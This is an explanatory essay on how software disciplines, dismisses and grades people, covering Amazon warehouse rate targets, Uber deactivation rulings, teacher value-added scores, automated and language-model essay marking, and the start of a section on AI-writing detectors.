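Amazon warned some warehouse workers over very small shortfalls or errors. Reuters' *Behind Amazon’s 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) describes a New Jersey worker who had beaten his target for weeks. In October 2017, managers warned him that he could be fired because he had slipped to 164 items an hour against a target of about 175. A New York worker was written up for four mistakes in a week of more than 15,800 correct picks. Amazon told Reuters that these write-ups did not accurately reflect its current policies. In 2021 it had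 announced that it would average idle time over a longer period.

A December 2024 report by staff of the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees US labour policy, describes Amazon's later practice more fully. The staff interviewed 135 workers and received 285 documents from Amazon. The company rejected the report and accused the investigators of twisting information to support a false narrative. The workers had volunteered their stories, so they may have had worse experiences than most, but the parts of the report based on Amazon's own letters and records are harder to dismiss.

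According to those letters, Amazon compares each worker's speed every week with that of others doing the same job in the same building. The slowest 5% may face discipline, and repeated discipline leads to dismissal. The process covers only entry-level staff who have worked at least 160 hours, and Amazon told the committee that the termination rate was very low.

With a cut-off based on rank, somebody is always in the slowest 5%, even if the whole team is fast. Suppose that 100 workers are equally good and that luck alone decides who is slowest each week. If everyone in the bottom five received a warning, and warnings stayed on file for a year, about 49 of the 100 would collect three or more. Amazon's process is less harsh, because discipline is not automatic for everyone in the bottom group. In 2020, discipline was also limited to people working at half the expected rate or less, though the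 committee could not establish whether that condition still applies. If Amazon has dropped it, luck has a much larger effect on who is disciplined.

Amazon also disciplines workers for "unknown idle time", when they are logged off without a valid reason or logged on but inactive. In one case in the company's records, a worker had accumulated 48 minutes between 7:30 and 12:10 and explained that he had needed the restroom several times. A manager confirmed that the restroom was open, exempted 14 minutes for walking there and back, and issued a first written warning for the remaining 34.

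This manager talked with the worker and used the authority to excuse time, which is more than many recruiters do with a recommendation. But the conversation still started from the software's figure. The worker had to justify 48 minutes, and the manager decided how many to subtract, much as Nadia adjusted the software's score. Someone who began by asking whether this employee was doing his job might have looked at the rest of his month first.

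The conversation may also come too late to be useful. In two cases in Amazon's records, the manager notified the worker of the consequences more than ten days after the alleged idle time. Few people can account for a particular half-hour after ten days. Some workers told the committee's staff that they time their own breaks or carry a notebook in case a manager asks.

Managers work under targets too. In several warehouses they must speak to the slowest workers every shift, and one manager told the committee's staff that her bosses blamed poor results on too few of these talks. If a warehouse misses its daily goals, its managers have to explain why. An internal Amazon analysis suggests that managers would not necessarily be more lenient without the software. When the company suspended discipline for speed and quality in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, managers wrote up more people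 for behaviour, attendance and safety. The pandemic may explain part of that increase, since it disrupted attendance and brought new safety rules.

Reports from other countries describe similar arrangements. PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon's Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan* quotes internal instructions that make the bottom 5% eligible for written warnings over quality. After the third and final warning, a worker can be fired. The instructions also set expectations at a level that 75% of workers meet or exceed, so a quarter of the workforce falls short by design. In Britain, Fairwork (2024), a research project on working conditions, describes a warehouse worker who must keep up an acceptable pace to avoid discipline but doesn't really know how the software calculates her target. Without knowing that, she cannot tell a manager which part of the calculation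 is wrong.

France's data protection regulator fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million in 2023 over its monitoring of workers, and the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million in December 2025. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*, the court accepted an indicator that records when a scanner has been inactive for more than ten minutes, but objected to Amazon keeping every indicator for 31 days without showing why it needed to. The court ruled on how Amazon collected and stored data, not on whether any warning was fair. Storing data for less time protects workers' privacy, but it could also remove the evidence a worker needs to contest a late warning, which is another reason to hold the conversation within a day or two.

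How far managers can overrule software also depends on what their employer allows. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) summarises internal documents seen by Business Insider about tools that recommend where to move workers during a shift. Managers kept overriding the tools, which they said missed what was happening on the floor and overreacted to brief slowdowns. Amazon concluded that recommendations alone would not change managers' behaviour and planned limits that the system would enforce. These tools assign work rather than discipline workers, but an employer could restrict overrides of disciplinary warnings in the same way, and the assurance that managers can intervene would then mean much less.

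### Drivers locked out of Uber

A platform such as Uber can dismiss a driver by deactivating his account, even if he has never met a manager. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on four drivers whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, an account of the ruling by the law firm BDK Advokati, gives Uber's description of the process. Software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud. Two members of an operational risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's output. Uber told each driver that the deactivation was final.

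The court held that Uber had deactivated three of the four drivers by automated processing alone, even though having two people check every case is a strong safeguard on paper. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts such decisions when they have legal or similarly significant effects. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's April 2023 case summary adds that Uber had failed to show that the work of its Kraków team was much more than symbolic. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which staff spoke to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent.

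The court reached the opposite conclusion in the fourth driver's case. Uber had interviewed him before it deactivated his account, so the court found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened.

Uber's staff may have studied the other three files carefully, but the court ruled on the evidence, and none of it showed that they had. An interview does not guarantee a better decision, since an employee can listen politely and then follow the software. It is useful because the driver may have information the software lacks. Suppose the software flags a driver because two accounts used the same phone. Two employees who read the same login records will probably agree that this looks like fraud. The driver can tell them that he lent the phone to his brother, also a driver, when his brother's screen broke, and they can check the repair receipt.

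The court ordered Uber to give the other three drivers meaningful information about the decisions, and rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. But it limited this right to decisions made solely by automated means, so the fourth driver, who had received an interview, lost his request for an explanation. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch legal commentary on the rulings, criticises this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. It points out that Austria's data protection authority had ordered an explanation in a case that was not fully automated. On the Amsterdam court's reading, a company that reviews cases properly may owe its drivers less information about the software, although they need it just as much to prepare for the interview.

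The court ruled the same day on Ola, a ride-hailing company with an Indian parent. That case is often mentioned alongside Uber's but concerned access to data. According to WageIndicator, drivers wanted to see their fraud probability scores, their earning profiles and information on how Ola allocated rides. The court ordered Ola to provide enough information for them to understand or challenge the decisions. A driver who can see a high fraud score may be able to correct a mistake behind it before losing his account.

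The Uber drivers won their case but did not immediately get their answers. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not complied with the earlier ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each additional day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

Most deactivated workers never reach a court and depend on the company's own appeal process. *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, published in The Batch, summarises an older Bloomberg investigation of Amazon Flex, whose drivers deliver parcels in their own cars. Deactivated drivers had ten days to appeal, and drivers and anonymous insiders said the replies seemed automated and appeals rarely succeeded. Drivers who lost their appeal could pay $200 for arbitration. Amazon said that human managers reviewed the drivers the software flagged and that no algorithm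 made the final decision.

More recent evidence suggests that many deactivations are mistaken. For *The Gig Trap*, published in 2025, Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas. Forty had lost access to an account, and the companies later cleared nearly half of these workers. The sample was small and not random, so that share may not hold for platforms in general.

Even complete figures on appeals would be hard to interpret. Suppose a platform deactivates 1,000 drivers, 100 of them wrongly, and that 60 of the wrongly deactivated drivers appeal along with 90 of the others. If the reviewer reinstates only those 60, 40% of appeals succeed, although only 10% of the deactivations were wrong. Almost no appeals would succeed if the reviewer rejected nearly all of them, even though the 1,000 decisions were the same. A low success rate can therefore mean either that the software is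 accurate or that the appeal process is useless, and finding out which would require an independent check of a random sample of deactivations.

Software can also reduce a driver's income without deactivating his account. In a collective claim against Uber in the Netherlands, the foundation WIE International alleges that Uber breaks the GDPR by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without human involvement. If such a system offered a driver fewer good rides every month until he quit, he would have no dismissal to appeal.

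### Teachers and value-added scores

In schools, the measure of performance can itself be a statistical estimate. Value-added scores are meant to separate a teacher's contribution to test results from the advantages and disadvantages that pupils bring with them. The software predicts each pupil's result, mainly from earlier tests, and compares it with the actual one. In its simplest form:

pupil's result = predicted result + teacher effect + error

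The error covers everything else, such as illness, lucky guesses or help from a tutor. Nobody can separate the teacher effect from the error for a single pupil, so the software averages the gap between actual and predicted results over the class and relies on the errors cancelling out.

In a class of 25, errors in predicting individual pupils' scores cancel only partly. Suppose the software predicts an average of 60 points and the class scores 57, so the teacher's estimated effect is −3. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the class average is 10/√25 = 2 points. The 95% range for the teacher's effect is then about −7 to +1, so the teacher could be very poor or slightly above average. Two pupils who were ill on the day and each scored 25 points below their predictions would account for 2 points of the 3-point shortfall.

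If the school dismissed every teacher with an estimate below −3, an exactly average teacher would have a 7% chance of losing her job in any one year and a 19% chance over three years. A teacher whose true effect was −3 would have a 50% chance of losing hers each year. Averaging over three classes would cut the standard error to about 1.2 points and the average teacher's risk to roughly 0.5%, but the school would need three years to collect the data. Real scores are less stable than in this example, because some errors, such as those caused by a fire alarm during the test, affect the whole class at once and do not average out over 25 pupils.

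In a 2010 study for the US Department of Education, Peter Schochet and Hanley Chiang estimated that comparing individual teachers with the average produced error rates of about 35% with one year of data and 25% with three. The same year, the economist Jesse Rothstein tested whether common models could isolate teachers' effects on learning. In those models, fifth-grade teachers appeared to affect how much their pupils had learned the year before, in fourth grade. This is probably because schools do not assign pupils to teachers at random, and earlier test scores do not fully capture the differences between pupils.

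Good evidence also supports the scores. Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff studied the school records of about 2.5 million American children and reported in 2014 that results rose or fell roughly as predicted when teachers with high or low scores changed schools or grades. They estimated that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise a class's combined lifetime earnings by about $250,000 in present value. A year earlier, Thomas Kane and colleagues had addressed the problem of assignment more directly by having schools assign classes to teachers at random. Teachers with better earlier ratings again produced larger gains, on average.

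These findings are compatible, because a measure can predict well on average across thousands of teachers and still be wrong about many individuals, which matters when deciding whether to dismiss one of them. Defenders of the scores can fairly reply that a head teacher's opinion is also unreliable, and that keeping a poor teacher harms another 25 children every year. Those points support using several years of scores together with other evidence, but they don't justify dismissing someone over one class's results.

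Houston's school district used scores from EVAAS, a system owned by the software company SAS, to help decide which teachers' contracts to end. Teachers could not check their scores because SAS kept its formulas secret, and the district did not verify the results itself. In May 2017 Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, held that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. He therefore let them go to trial on their claim that the district had violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures before the government takes away something protected, in this case their jobs. He rejected their argument that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for decisions, because a public body may rationally use an imperfect measure. The parties settled that autumn, before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that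 the teachers could not verify.

A Houston head teacher who doubted a teacher's score could observe lessons and disagree with the result but, like the teacher, she could not find the mistake. Even the district could not easily correct a single score, because the system calculated teachers' scores relative to one another, so changing one could change the others.

In 2009, Washington, DC, introduced IMPACT, a system that rated teachers by combining value-added scores with classroom observations. The city dismissed 165 teachers for poor ratings in 2010 and 206 in 2011. Value-added scores at first made up half of the rating for teachers of tested subjects and grades, but fewer than a fifth of the city's teachers had them. Most of the dismissals therefore probably depended on observations by people.

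The score did matter for Sarah Wysocki, a teacher who lost her job in 2011 after favourable observations. The Washington Post reported that she suspected cheating at her pupils' previous school had inflated their earlier results. The city rejected her appeal and nobody established that she was right, but under the formula such cheating could lower a teacher's score. If cheating raises the predictions for half a class by 10 points, the average prediction rises by 5, and a teacher whose true effect is +2 receives a score of −3. Someone who watches her teach can see that the score looks odd, and with access to the earlier answer sheets could find out why. In 2013 the city also disclosed calculation errors that had produced wrong ratings for 44 teachers, one of whom it had dismissed.

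The evidence on IMPACT as a whole is fairly positive. Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff compared teachers just above and just below the rating that put them at risk of dismissal. They reported in 2015 that the threat raised voluntary departures by 11 percentage points and improved the later ratings of those who stayed. Those ratings came from IMPACT itself, so part of the improvement may have come from teachers learning what observers wanted to see. With Melinda Adnot and Veronica Katz, they found in 2017 that when low-rated teachers left, their replacements raised pupils' maths results by about a fifth of a standard deviation. IMPACT also included bonuses and feedback, so these studies cannot show that value-added scores caused the gains, or that software alone would have picked the right teachers.

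### Language models and the choice of whom to dismiss

Amazon's rates and Houston's scores at least came from a fixed calculation. A manager who has to cut two posts can now paste her notes on eight employees into a chatbot and ask whom to let go. The ranking may change if she reorders the names or rewords the question. It also depends almost entirely on what she wrote. If her notes describe one man as "difficult" because he complained about unpaid overtime, the model may repeat her grudge in what looks like a neutral assessment. She would then feel that a second opinion had confirmed her view. Unless she saves the conversation, he can't find out that a model was involved.

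In February 2025, US federal employees received an email asking them to list about five things they had accomplished in the previous week. NBC News, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials expected to feed the answers to a language model to help decide whether jobs were necessary. Elon Musk, who was leading the government's cost-cutting drive, said that typing some words and pressing send was enough to pass. The NBC report described a plan, and does not show that anyone lost their job because of a model's judgement.

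Commercial polls suggest that such use is common. Webster cites one by the careers company Resume Builder in which half of all managers said they used AI to inform consequential decisions about their staff, including promotions, raises and terminations. This doesn't show how many managers use AI to decide whom to dismiss, because the figure also covers raises and promotions, and could include managers who only asked a chatbot to polish a dismissal letter. The OECD's figure for software that sanctions poor performance is much lower, but its survey covered firms' tools and would have missed managers who consult a chatbot privately.

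Public debate often groups together workers dismissed by software and workers replaced by it. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* (2026), for example, describes a set of laws aimed at both job losses and workplace surveillance, while measures such as California's SB 947 and the EU's Platform Work Directive concern decisions about individual workers. Suppose a company closes 40 of 100 call-centre posts because a chatbot can answer simple enquiries. That decision depends on what the chatbot can do, not on how well anyone performed. If the company then uses software to rank the 100 employees and dismisses the bottom 40, it is also judging individuals. A manager who knows the staff might notice that the software has marked down an excellent employee because she takes the longest and hardest calls, and could take her off the list. But someone else would lose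 their job instead, because the manager is reviewing only who leaves, not whether the chatbot can replace 40 people.

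## How software marks essays and awards grades

A teacher can check software more easily than most reviewers can, because she has the essay it marked. A history teacher with thirty essays and one evening can read any of them and decide whether 11 out of 20 is fair. It is harder for her to find out how the software arrived at that mark, which depends on the kind of software her school uses.

### Three ways to produce a mark

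Developers build a scoring engine to reproduce the marks that people would give. They collect a few thousand answers that examiners have already marked, measure features of each answer, such as its length and vocabulary, and look for the combination of features that best predicts the examiners' marks. An invented engine for an essay marked out of 6 might use this rule:

mark = 1 + 0.005 × words + 0.3 × linking words per 100 − 0.2 × spelling mistakes per 100

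In a simplified example, an essay of 400 words with two linking words and three spelling mistakes per 100 would get 3 marks. Real engines can use well over a thousand features, and some newer ones use neural networks whose workings even experts cannot follow. Williamson (2026) notes in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exam regulator Ofqual, that such engines are well established in the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, and in the TOEFL English test.

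A general language model can mark essays without first being trained on marked answers. The teacher gives it the essay and the marking criteria, and it returns a mark, usually with reasons. This is attractive for exams that rarely reuse a question, since nobody has to build a scoring engine for each question. But the same essay may get a different mark if the model marks it again, and the company that owns the model can change the model without warning. As with CV grades, the model's stated reasons may not be what produced the mark.

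The third method uses a statistical model to predict grades from information other than the pupil's work, such as the pupil's earlier results and how previous pupils at the school did. Exam authorities used it in 2020, when the pandemic left them with no exam papers to mark.

None of these methods establishes who wrote an essay, which is the job of separate detection software.

### What agreement measures

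The usual test of marking software is how closely its marks agree with those of human markers. The simplest measure is the percentage of essays that get the same mark from both, but it can be misleading. If two markers each pass 90% of essays at random, they will still agree on 82% of them.

Researchers therefore often use quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK:

QWK = 1 − D/E

D is the average squared difference between the two markers' marks for the same essays. E is what that average would be if someone shuffled one marker's marks at random. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the marks agree no better than shuffled ones. Because the formula squares the differences, a disagreement of three marks counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one.

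Even a high QWK does not show that the software measures good writing. In most classes, pupils who write more also tend to write better, so the invented engine could agree well with examiners largely by counting words. A pupil who discovers this can raise her mark from 3 to 4 by repeating herself until her 400 words become 600, though an examiner would notice the repetition. The engine's agreement figures do not reflect this problem because they came from pupils who had no reason to pad their essays.

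This can happen with real systems. Williamson cites research in which engines built on a language model were more easily fooled than an older engine by off-topic essays and essays with shuffled words. Pupils who know that software marks their work may also learn to write in whatever style it rewards.

Human marks are an imperfect standard too. If examiners undervalue essays in untidy handwriting, an engine trained on the marks they give to typed copies can mark those essays more accurately and so agree with the examiners less. Examiners often disagree with each other for individual reasons that partly even out when many of them mark the papers, whereas an engine that marks down short sentences does so for every pupil who writes them.

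### Texas

In December 2023, Texas began using a scoring engine for written answers on STAAR, its state tests. According to a Texas Tribune article carried by KSAT, people review about a quarter of the scores. The system sends them answers that the engine scored with low confidence and unusual answers, such as those with a lot of slang. State officials stress that the engine is not generative AI like ChatGPT and does not learn from one answer to the next.

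The Texas Education Agency argues for the system mainly on cost and speed. It says that scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many human scorers, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. More than 3.2 million students took the reading tests in spring 2026, so the saving is roughly $5 or $6 per student.

School districts can ask for a person to rescore an answer. They made 2,758 requests for the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. More than 13,300 scores rose in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025, but requests had tripled, so the success rate fell from roughly 31% to 21%. This suggests that districts had begun to send in weaker cases. It also fits the explanation of Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, that superintendents had told one another about the process.

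The engine had given 58% of the scores that rose, and people had given 42%. But if the engine scored three-quarters of all answers, its scores were less than half as likely as people's to be raised. This does not show that the engine is more accurate, because the system deliberately sends people the answers that are hardest to score.

Rescore requests are also far from a random sample, because a district pays $50 for each score that does not change and so looks for pupils whose results could make a difference. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests, and 34% came back with a higher score. If the other scores stayed the same, it owed about $168,000. Dallas estimates that its requests and the state's automatic rescores together raised one school's rating from a D to a C and four from a C to a B. Ratings matter in Texas because the state can take over a district after years of poor results.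 A district with less money, or fewer staff to reread essays, would find fewer errors in the same set of scores.

The agency points out that under 0.5% of all written answers in reading changed score. This figure does not measure the error rate, because most of the other answers were never rescored. Districts have no reason to query a score that is too high. The agency's automatic rescoring is similarly one-sided, because it covers longer answers by students one point short of the next performance level but not by those who only just reached it.

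A fair comparison would take a random sample of answers of similar difficulty, some scored by the engine and some by people, and have experienced scorers rescore them without knowing the original scores. It would count scores that were too high as well as too low. Some scores would change even if nobody had made a mistake, because two careful people can disagree about an essay.

### England's grades in 2020

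When England cancelled its exams in spring 2020, Ofqual asked schools for the grade teachers thought each pupil would have achieved in each subject, and for a ranking of the pupils from strongest to weakest. For most large classes, Ofqual's model used the ranking but not the teachers' grades.

The model started with the grades that earlier pupils at the same school had achieved in the subject, over as many as three years for A levels, the exams that decide most university places. It then adjusted these for the new pupils' earlier exam results. For each grade:

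share of the class = past share at the school + r × (share predicted for this class − share predicted for past classes)

The two predictions came from the national relationship between pupils' earlier results and their later grades, and r was the proportion of the class with earlier results on record. In a hypothetical school, 60 pupils took A-level chemistry over the previous three years and none got an A*, the top grade. The 2020 class has 20 pupils, all with earlier results on record, and those results are slightly better than the earlier results of the previous 60.

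| Grade | Past pupils | Adjustment | Calculated share | Pupils out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | +2 points | 2% | 0 |
| A | 10% | +3 points | 13% | 3 |
| B | 30% | 0 | 30% | 6 |
| C | 40% | −3 points | 37% | 7 |
| D | 20% | −2 points | 18% | 4 |

(The last column rounds the running total down the table to whole pupils.)

The best pupil in the class is outstanding, and her teachers gave her an A*. The table has room for only 0.4 of an A*, so she gets an A. Her teachers have already ranked her first and can do nothing more for her. If they move someone else up the ranking, another pupil has to move down. At a school where 5% of earlier pupils had failed, the pupil ranked last out of 20 could fail in the same way, even if no one who taught him thought he deserved it. (The real model also set grade boundaries nationally, which could shift some results.)

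Ofqual treated small classes differently because a few past results are a weak basis for predicting the next pupil's grade. Where a school had about five entries or fewer, taking this year and recent years together, Ofqual used the teachers' grades, so the same chemistry pupil would have kept her A* in a class of four. For between five and 15 entries, it combined the teachers' grades with the model's, and above 15 it used the model's grades.

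This rule was statistically reasonable, but it favoured schools with small classes because teachers' grades were usually generous. Accepting teachers' grades everywhere would have raised the share of A and A* grades by about 12 percentage points in one year. Private schools tend to have smaller A-level classes, and under the model the proportion of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 at state comprehensives.

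On 13 August 2020, A-level pupils in England received grades calculated by a model. It set 39.1% of grades lower than teachers had proposed, mostly by one grade, and about 2% higher. After four days of protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the model, and pupils received the teachers' grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher.

The model kept the 2020 national results close to those of earlier years, as its designers intended, but it was much less reliable for individual pupils. Like the value-added scores used to dismiss teachers, it could be accurate on average and still unfair to a particular person. Ofqual had tested the model by predicting the 2019 results. No teacher rankings existed for that year, so Ofqual ranked pupils by their actual exam performance. The model therefore had better information than it would have in 2020, yet it still got a substantial minority of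 grades wrong.

People at every school also took part in the process, but they acted before the model ran and could not change its output. At first, pupils could not appeal against their teachers' judgement of them. An exceptional pupil could not show what she was capable of, because the model did not use her work.

### Language models that read the essay

A language model at least works from the essay itself. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o (released in May 2024) and GPT-5.1 Instant (November 2025), on 50 essays by first-year bioscience students at a British university. Each essay was about 1,500 words long and had been marked by one academic using seven criteria.

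The academics gave a mean mark of 66, and the models' means ranged from about 4 marks lower to 7 higher, depending on the model and the instructions. When the researchers repeated the same request in a new chat, the overall mark typically changed by only a mark or two.

The models agreed with human markers much less on single essays, with differences of up to 24 marks. The researchers estimated that the models would give about 16 marks more to an essay that a human had marked at 50, and about 13 fewer to one marked at 80. Both essays would then get 66 or 67, although in Britain 50 is just enough for a lower second and 80 is well into the first-class range. Showing the models examples of human marks and feedback helped only a little.

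Part of this pattern would appear with any second marker. The academic who gave an essay 50 may have marked it harshly, so a colleague would probably give it more. If two human markers' marks had a correlation of 0.6 and the same average and spread, the colleague would give that essay about 56, and would give an essay the academic marked at 80 about 74. Chance could therefore explain perhaps 6 marks of the gap at each end. The rest seems to come from the models, which spread their marks less widely than the academics did, whichever instructions the researchers gave them.

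Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* reports a test of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all released between December 2025 and March 2026. According to the University of Cambridge, the researchers used 761 psychology essays by 125 students at three British universities. They tried several sets of instructions and kept the best. These are the results for the three models' combined marks:

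| University | Same degree class as the human mark | Average difference in marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

At Cambridge, the QWK was close to what the researchers would expect between two human markers, so for some essays a current model may be about as good as a second examiner. The results for the other two universities show that a university can't rely much on figures from elsewhere. The share of essays that the software puts in the same degree class as the human marker also needs to be compared with a baseline. If 55% of essays deserve an upper second, software that gave every essay 65 would get the class right 55% of the time.

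Combining models did not solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Their marks agreed more closely with one another than with the human marks, and all of the models gave middling marks too often. They also gave slightly higher marks to essays that were longer, had longer sentences or used a wider vocabulary, though these features made almost no difference to the human marks. Students could easily learn to exploit this.

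The kind of task seems to matter as much as the model. In *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with human markers on structured questions, essays and scientific plots. They concluded that the validity of a model's marks depends on how far the format lets a marker tie them to explicit criteria. A physics question can, for example, give one mark for the right equation and another for the right units. Marks are harder to justify this way when a criterion separates "excellent" from "outstanding" arguments, and Kay and colleagues suspect that such wording contributed to the middling marks in their study.

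### When the model knows who wrote the essay

Describing the pupil to a model can also change its feedback. Mei Tan, Lena Phalen and Dorottya Demszky of Stanford University asked four models for feedback on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13. They then resubmitted the essays with randomly assigned descriptions of the writer's race, sex, motivation, achievement, disability or command of English. Any consistent difference in the feedback therefore came from the description.

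According to Fox News' *Study finds more AI praise for Black students, softer treatment of females*, students described as Black got more praise and encouragement from AI, while those described as Hispanic got more grammar corrections. Feedback to students described as white dealt more often with argument and evidence. Sparks (2026) reports in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* that girls were more likely to receive comments such as "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!"

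Some differences in feedback are good teaching. A pupil still learning English may well need more help with grammar, and the researchers say they do not want identical feedback for everyone. But these essays were identical, so the extra grammar corrections did not reflect extra mistakes. A pupil who hears only praise also misses criticism that would improve her next essay. A teacher would not notice these differences, because she sees only one version of the feedback, and it looks kind and sensible.

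The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023), GPT-4o (2024), Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and Llama 3.3 70B (2024). Newer models may behave differently, but the findings still matter to schools because models like these have powered educational products such as MagicSchool, and teachers may not know which model their product uses.

The study concerned feedback, but ETS, a large American testing organisation, also found differences between groups in marks. Its researchers had GPT-4o mark more than 13,000 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. Compared with human markers, it penalised Asian American pupils more than others, FutureEd reports. Leaving out the pupil's name is a sensible precaution, but it may not be enough. According to Williamson, the ETS researchers also found that the model predicted a writer's ethnicity from the essay better than it predicted the essay's score.

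### Comparing essays instead of marking them

The best evidence for AI markers comes from a different task. In comparative judgement, a judge reads two pieces of writing and decides which is better, without giving either a mark. After thousands of such decisions, a statistical model places every piece on one scale. In the usual version, the probability that piece A beats piece B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

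where a and b are their positions on the scale. If A is one unit ahead, it should win 73% of the time, and at three units 95%. The software chooses the positions that best fit all the decisions.

The British company No More Marking, which runs writing assessments for schools, first asked language models to mark each piece separately. Its article *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that the models made baffling errors and often disagreed with teachers. They did much better when asked to compare pieces. In an assessment of about 70,000 pieces by pupils aged 11 to 14 from 177 secondary schools, the AI agreed with 83% of 133,983 decisions by teachers.

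The improvement plausibly comes from comparing essays directly. A model that gives both a good and an excellent essay 67 may well pick the excellent one if it has to choose between them. People have similar trouble with absolute marks. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* points out that markers who return to a piece after a few weeks often change their minds.

The 83% is not comparable with the 63% from Cambridge, because a random choice would match a teacher's half the time and some pairs are easy to judge. Agreement between teachers is a better comparison. Schools Week reports that in an earlier trial with 5,251 pupils, the AI agreed with 81% of teachers' decisions, while teachers in the previous comparable assessment had agreed with each other 87% of the time. If all errors were independent and all pairs equally difficult, 87% agreement between teachers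 would mean that each teacher was right about 93% of the time, and 83% agreement with teachers would mean that the AI was right about 88% of the time. A single AI decision would then be slightly worse than a teacher's, but a school can afford many more of them. The Research Schools Network reports that agreement was lower in history, at 77%. This may be because judges in that subject have to assess knowledge as well as writing.

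No More Marking also looked at the largest disagreements between teachers and the AI, and attributed all of them to human error. In the biggest one, a teacher had rejected a good piece that was hard to read, while the AI had worked from an accurate typed copy. Using typed copies helps pupils with poor handwriting. But the company sells this service and analysed its own data. It also measured the size of each disagreement on a scale built largely from the AI's decisions, since most schools followed its advice to let AI make 90% of the decisions. On such a scale, a teacher who sees a quality that the AI consistently misses would appear to be wrong. Outside examiners could settle the matter by judging the disputed pairs without knowing which piece the teacher had chosen and which the AI had.

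Someone still has to decide where on the scale a pass begins before comparative judgement can be used to award grades. A ranking also does not show pupils how to improve.

### Teachers who see the software's mark first

In most of these studies, people had marked the work without seeing the software's answer, but a teacher who uses a marking tool will usually see its mark first. Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos tested how this affects teachers' grading in an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. According to PsyPost, each teacher graded student work that came with a deliberately wrong score, randomly labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human colleague.

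EducationHQ reports that teachers were more likely to accept unfairly harsh scores if they thought the scores came from AI. The labels were random, so it is hard to attribute the difference to anything except the supposed source. The result also fits the experiment by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, in which wrong advice seemed to sway recruiters more when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person. The finding is awkward for schools that rely on teachers to catch mistakes, because these teachers had the work in front of them.

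Comparing the two labels cannot show how the teachers would have marked without a suggestion. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered a trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, in which some teachers see no suggestion and others see a suggested grade, either alone or with a short explanation. Another registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, is designed to test whether access to AI reduces or magnifies differences in the marks teachers give to pupils with different names. Either result is possible, because a suggested grade could correct a teacher's bias or introduce a new one.

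Anchoring would be particularly harmful with a model that gives middling marks. For example, a lecturer might have given one essay 80 and another 48, where the pass mark is 50. If the software suggests 67 and 66, and she moves halfway towards each suggestion, she gives them 73.5 and 57. The gap between the two students shrinks from 32 marks to 16.5, and the weaker one passes. Each mark looks defensible by itself, so a colleague who checks only one of the essays may see nothing wrong.

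Her university may take the result as evidence that the software works. Her marks differed from the software's by an average of 15.5 before she saw its suggestions and by less than 8 afterwards, although the software had not improved. An evaluation of a marking tool therefore has to use marks that teachers gave before they saw the tool's.

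## How software flags students for cheating or risk of failure

A flag is only supposed to make somebody look more closely, whereas a mark goes on a student's record. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)* compares the state's dropout flags to a car's "check engine" light, which a mechanic can follow up by inspecting the engine. A lecturer who receives a flag for AI-written text may have only a score and an essay she has already read. Plagiarism software shows the copied passage beside its source, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that AI detectors cannot cite evidence of this kind.

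### How a detector scores a text

Many detectors measure how predictable the words are. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so after "the nurse took the patient's" it rates "temperature" as likely and "bicycle" as very unlikely. The detector runs the essay through such a model and calculates its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word, p₂ to the second, and so on. The perplexity is 10 if every word had a probability of one in 10, and 50 if every word had a probability of one in 50. Chatbots tend to pick likely words, so low perplexity counts as a sign of AI. But people also write predictably, especially if they have a small vocabulary or are filling in a standard lab report.

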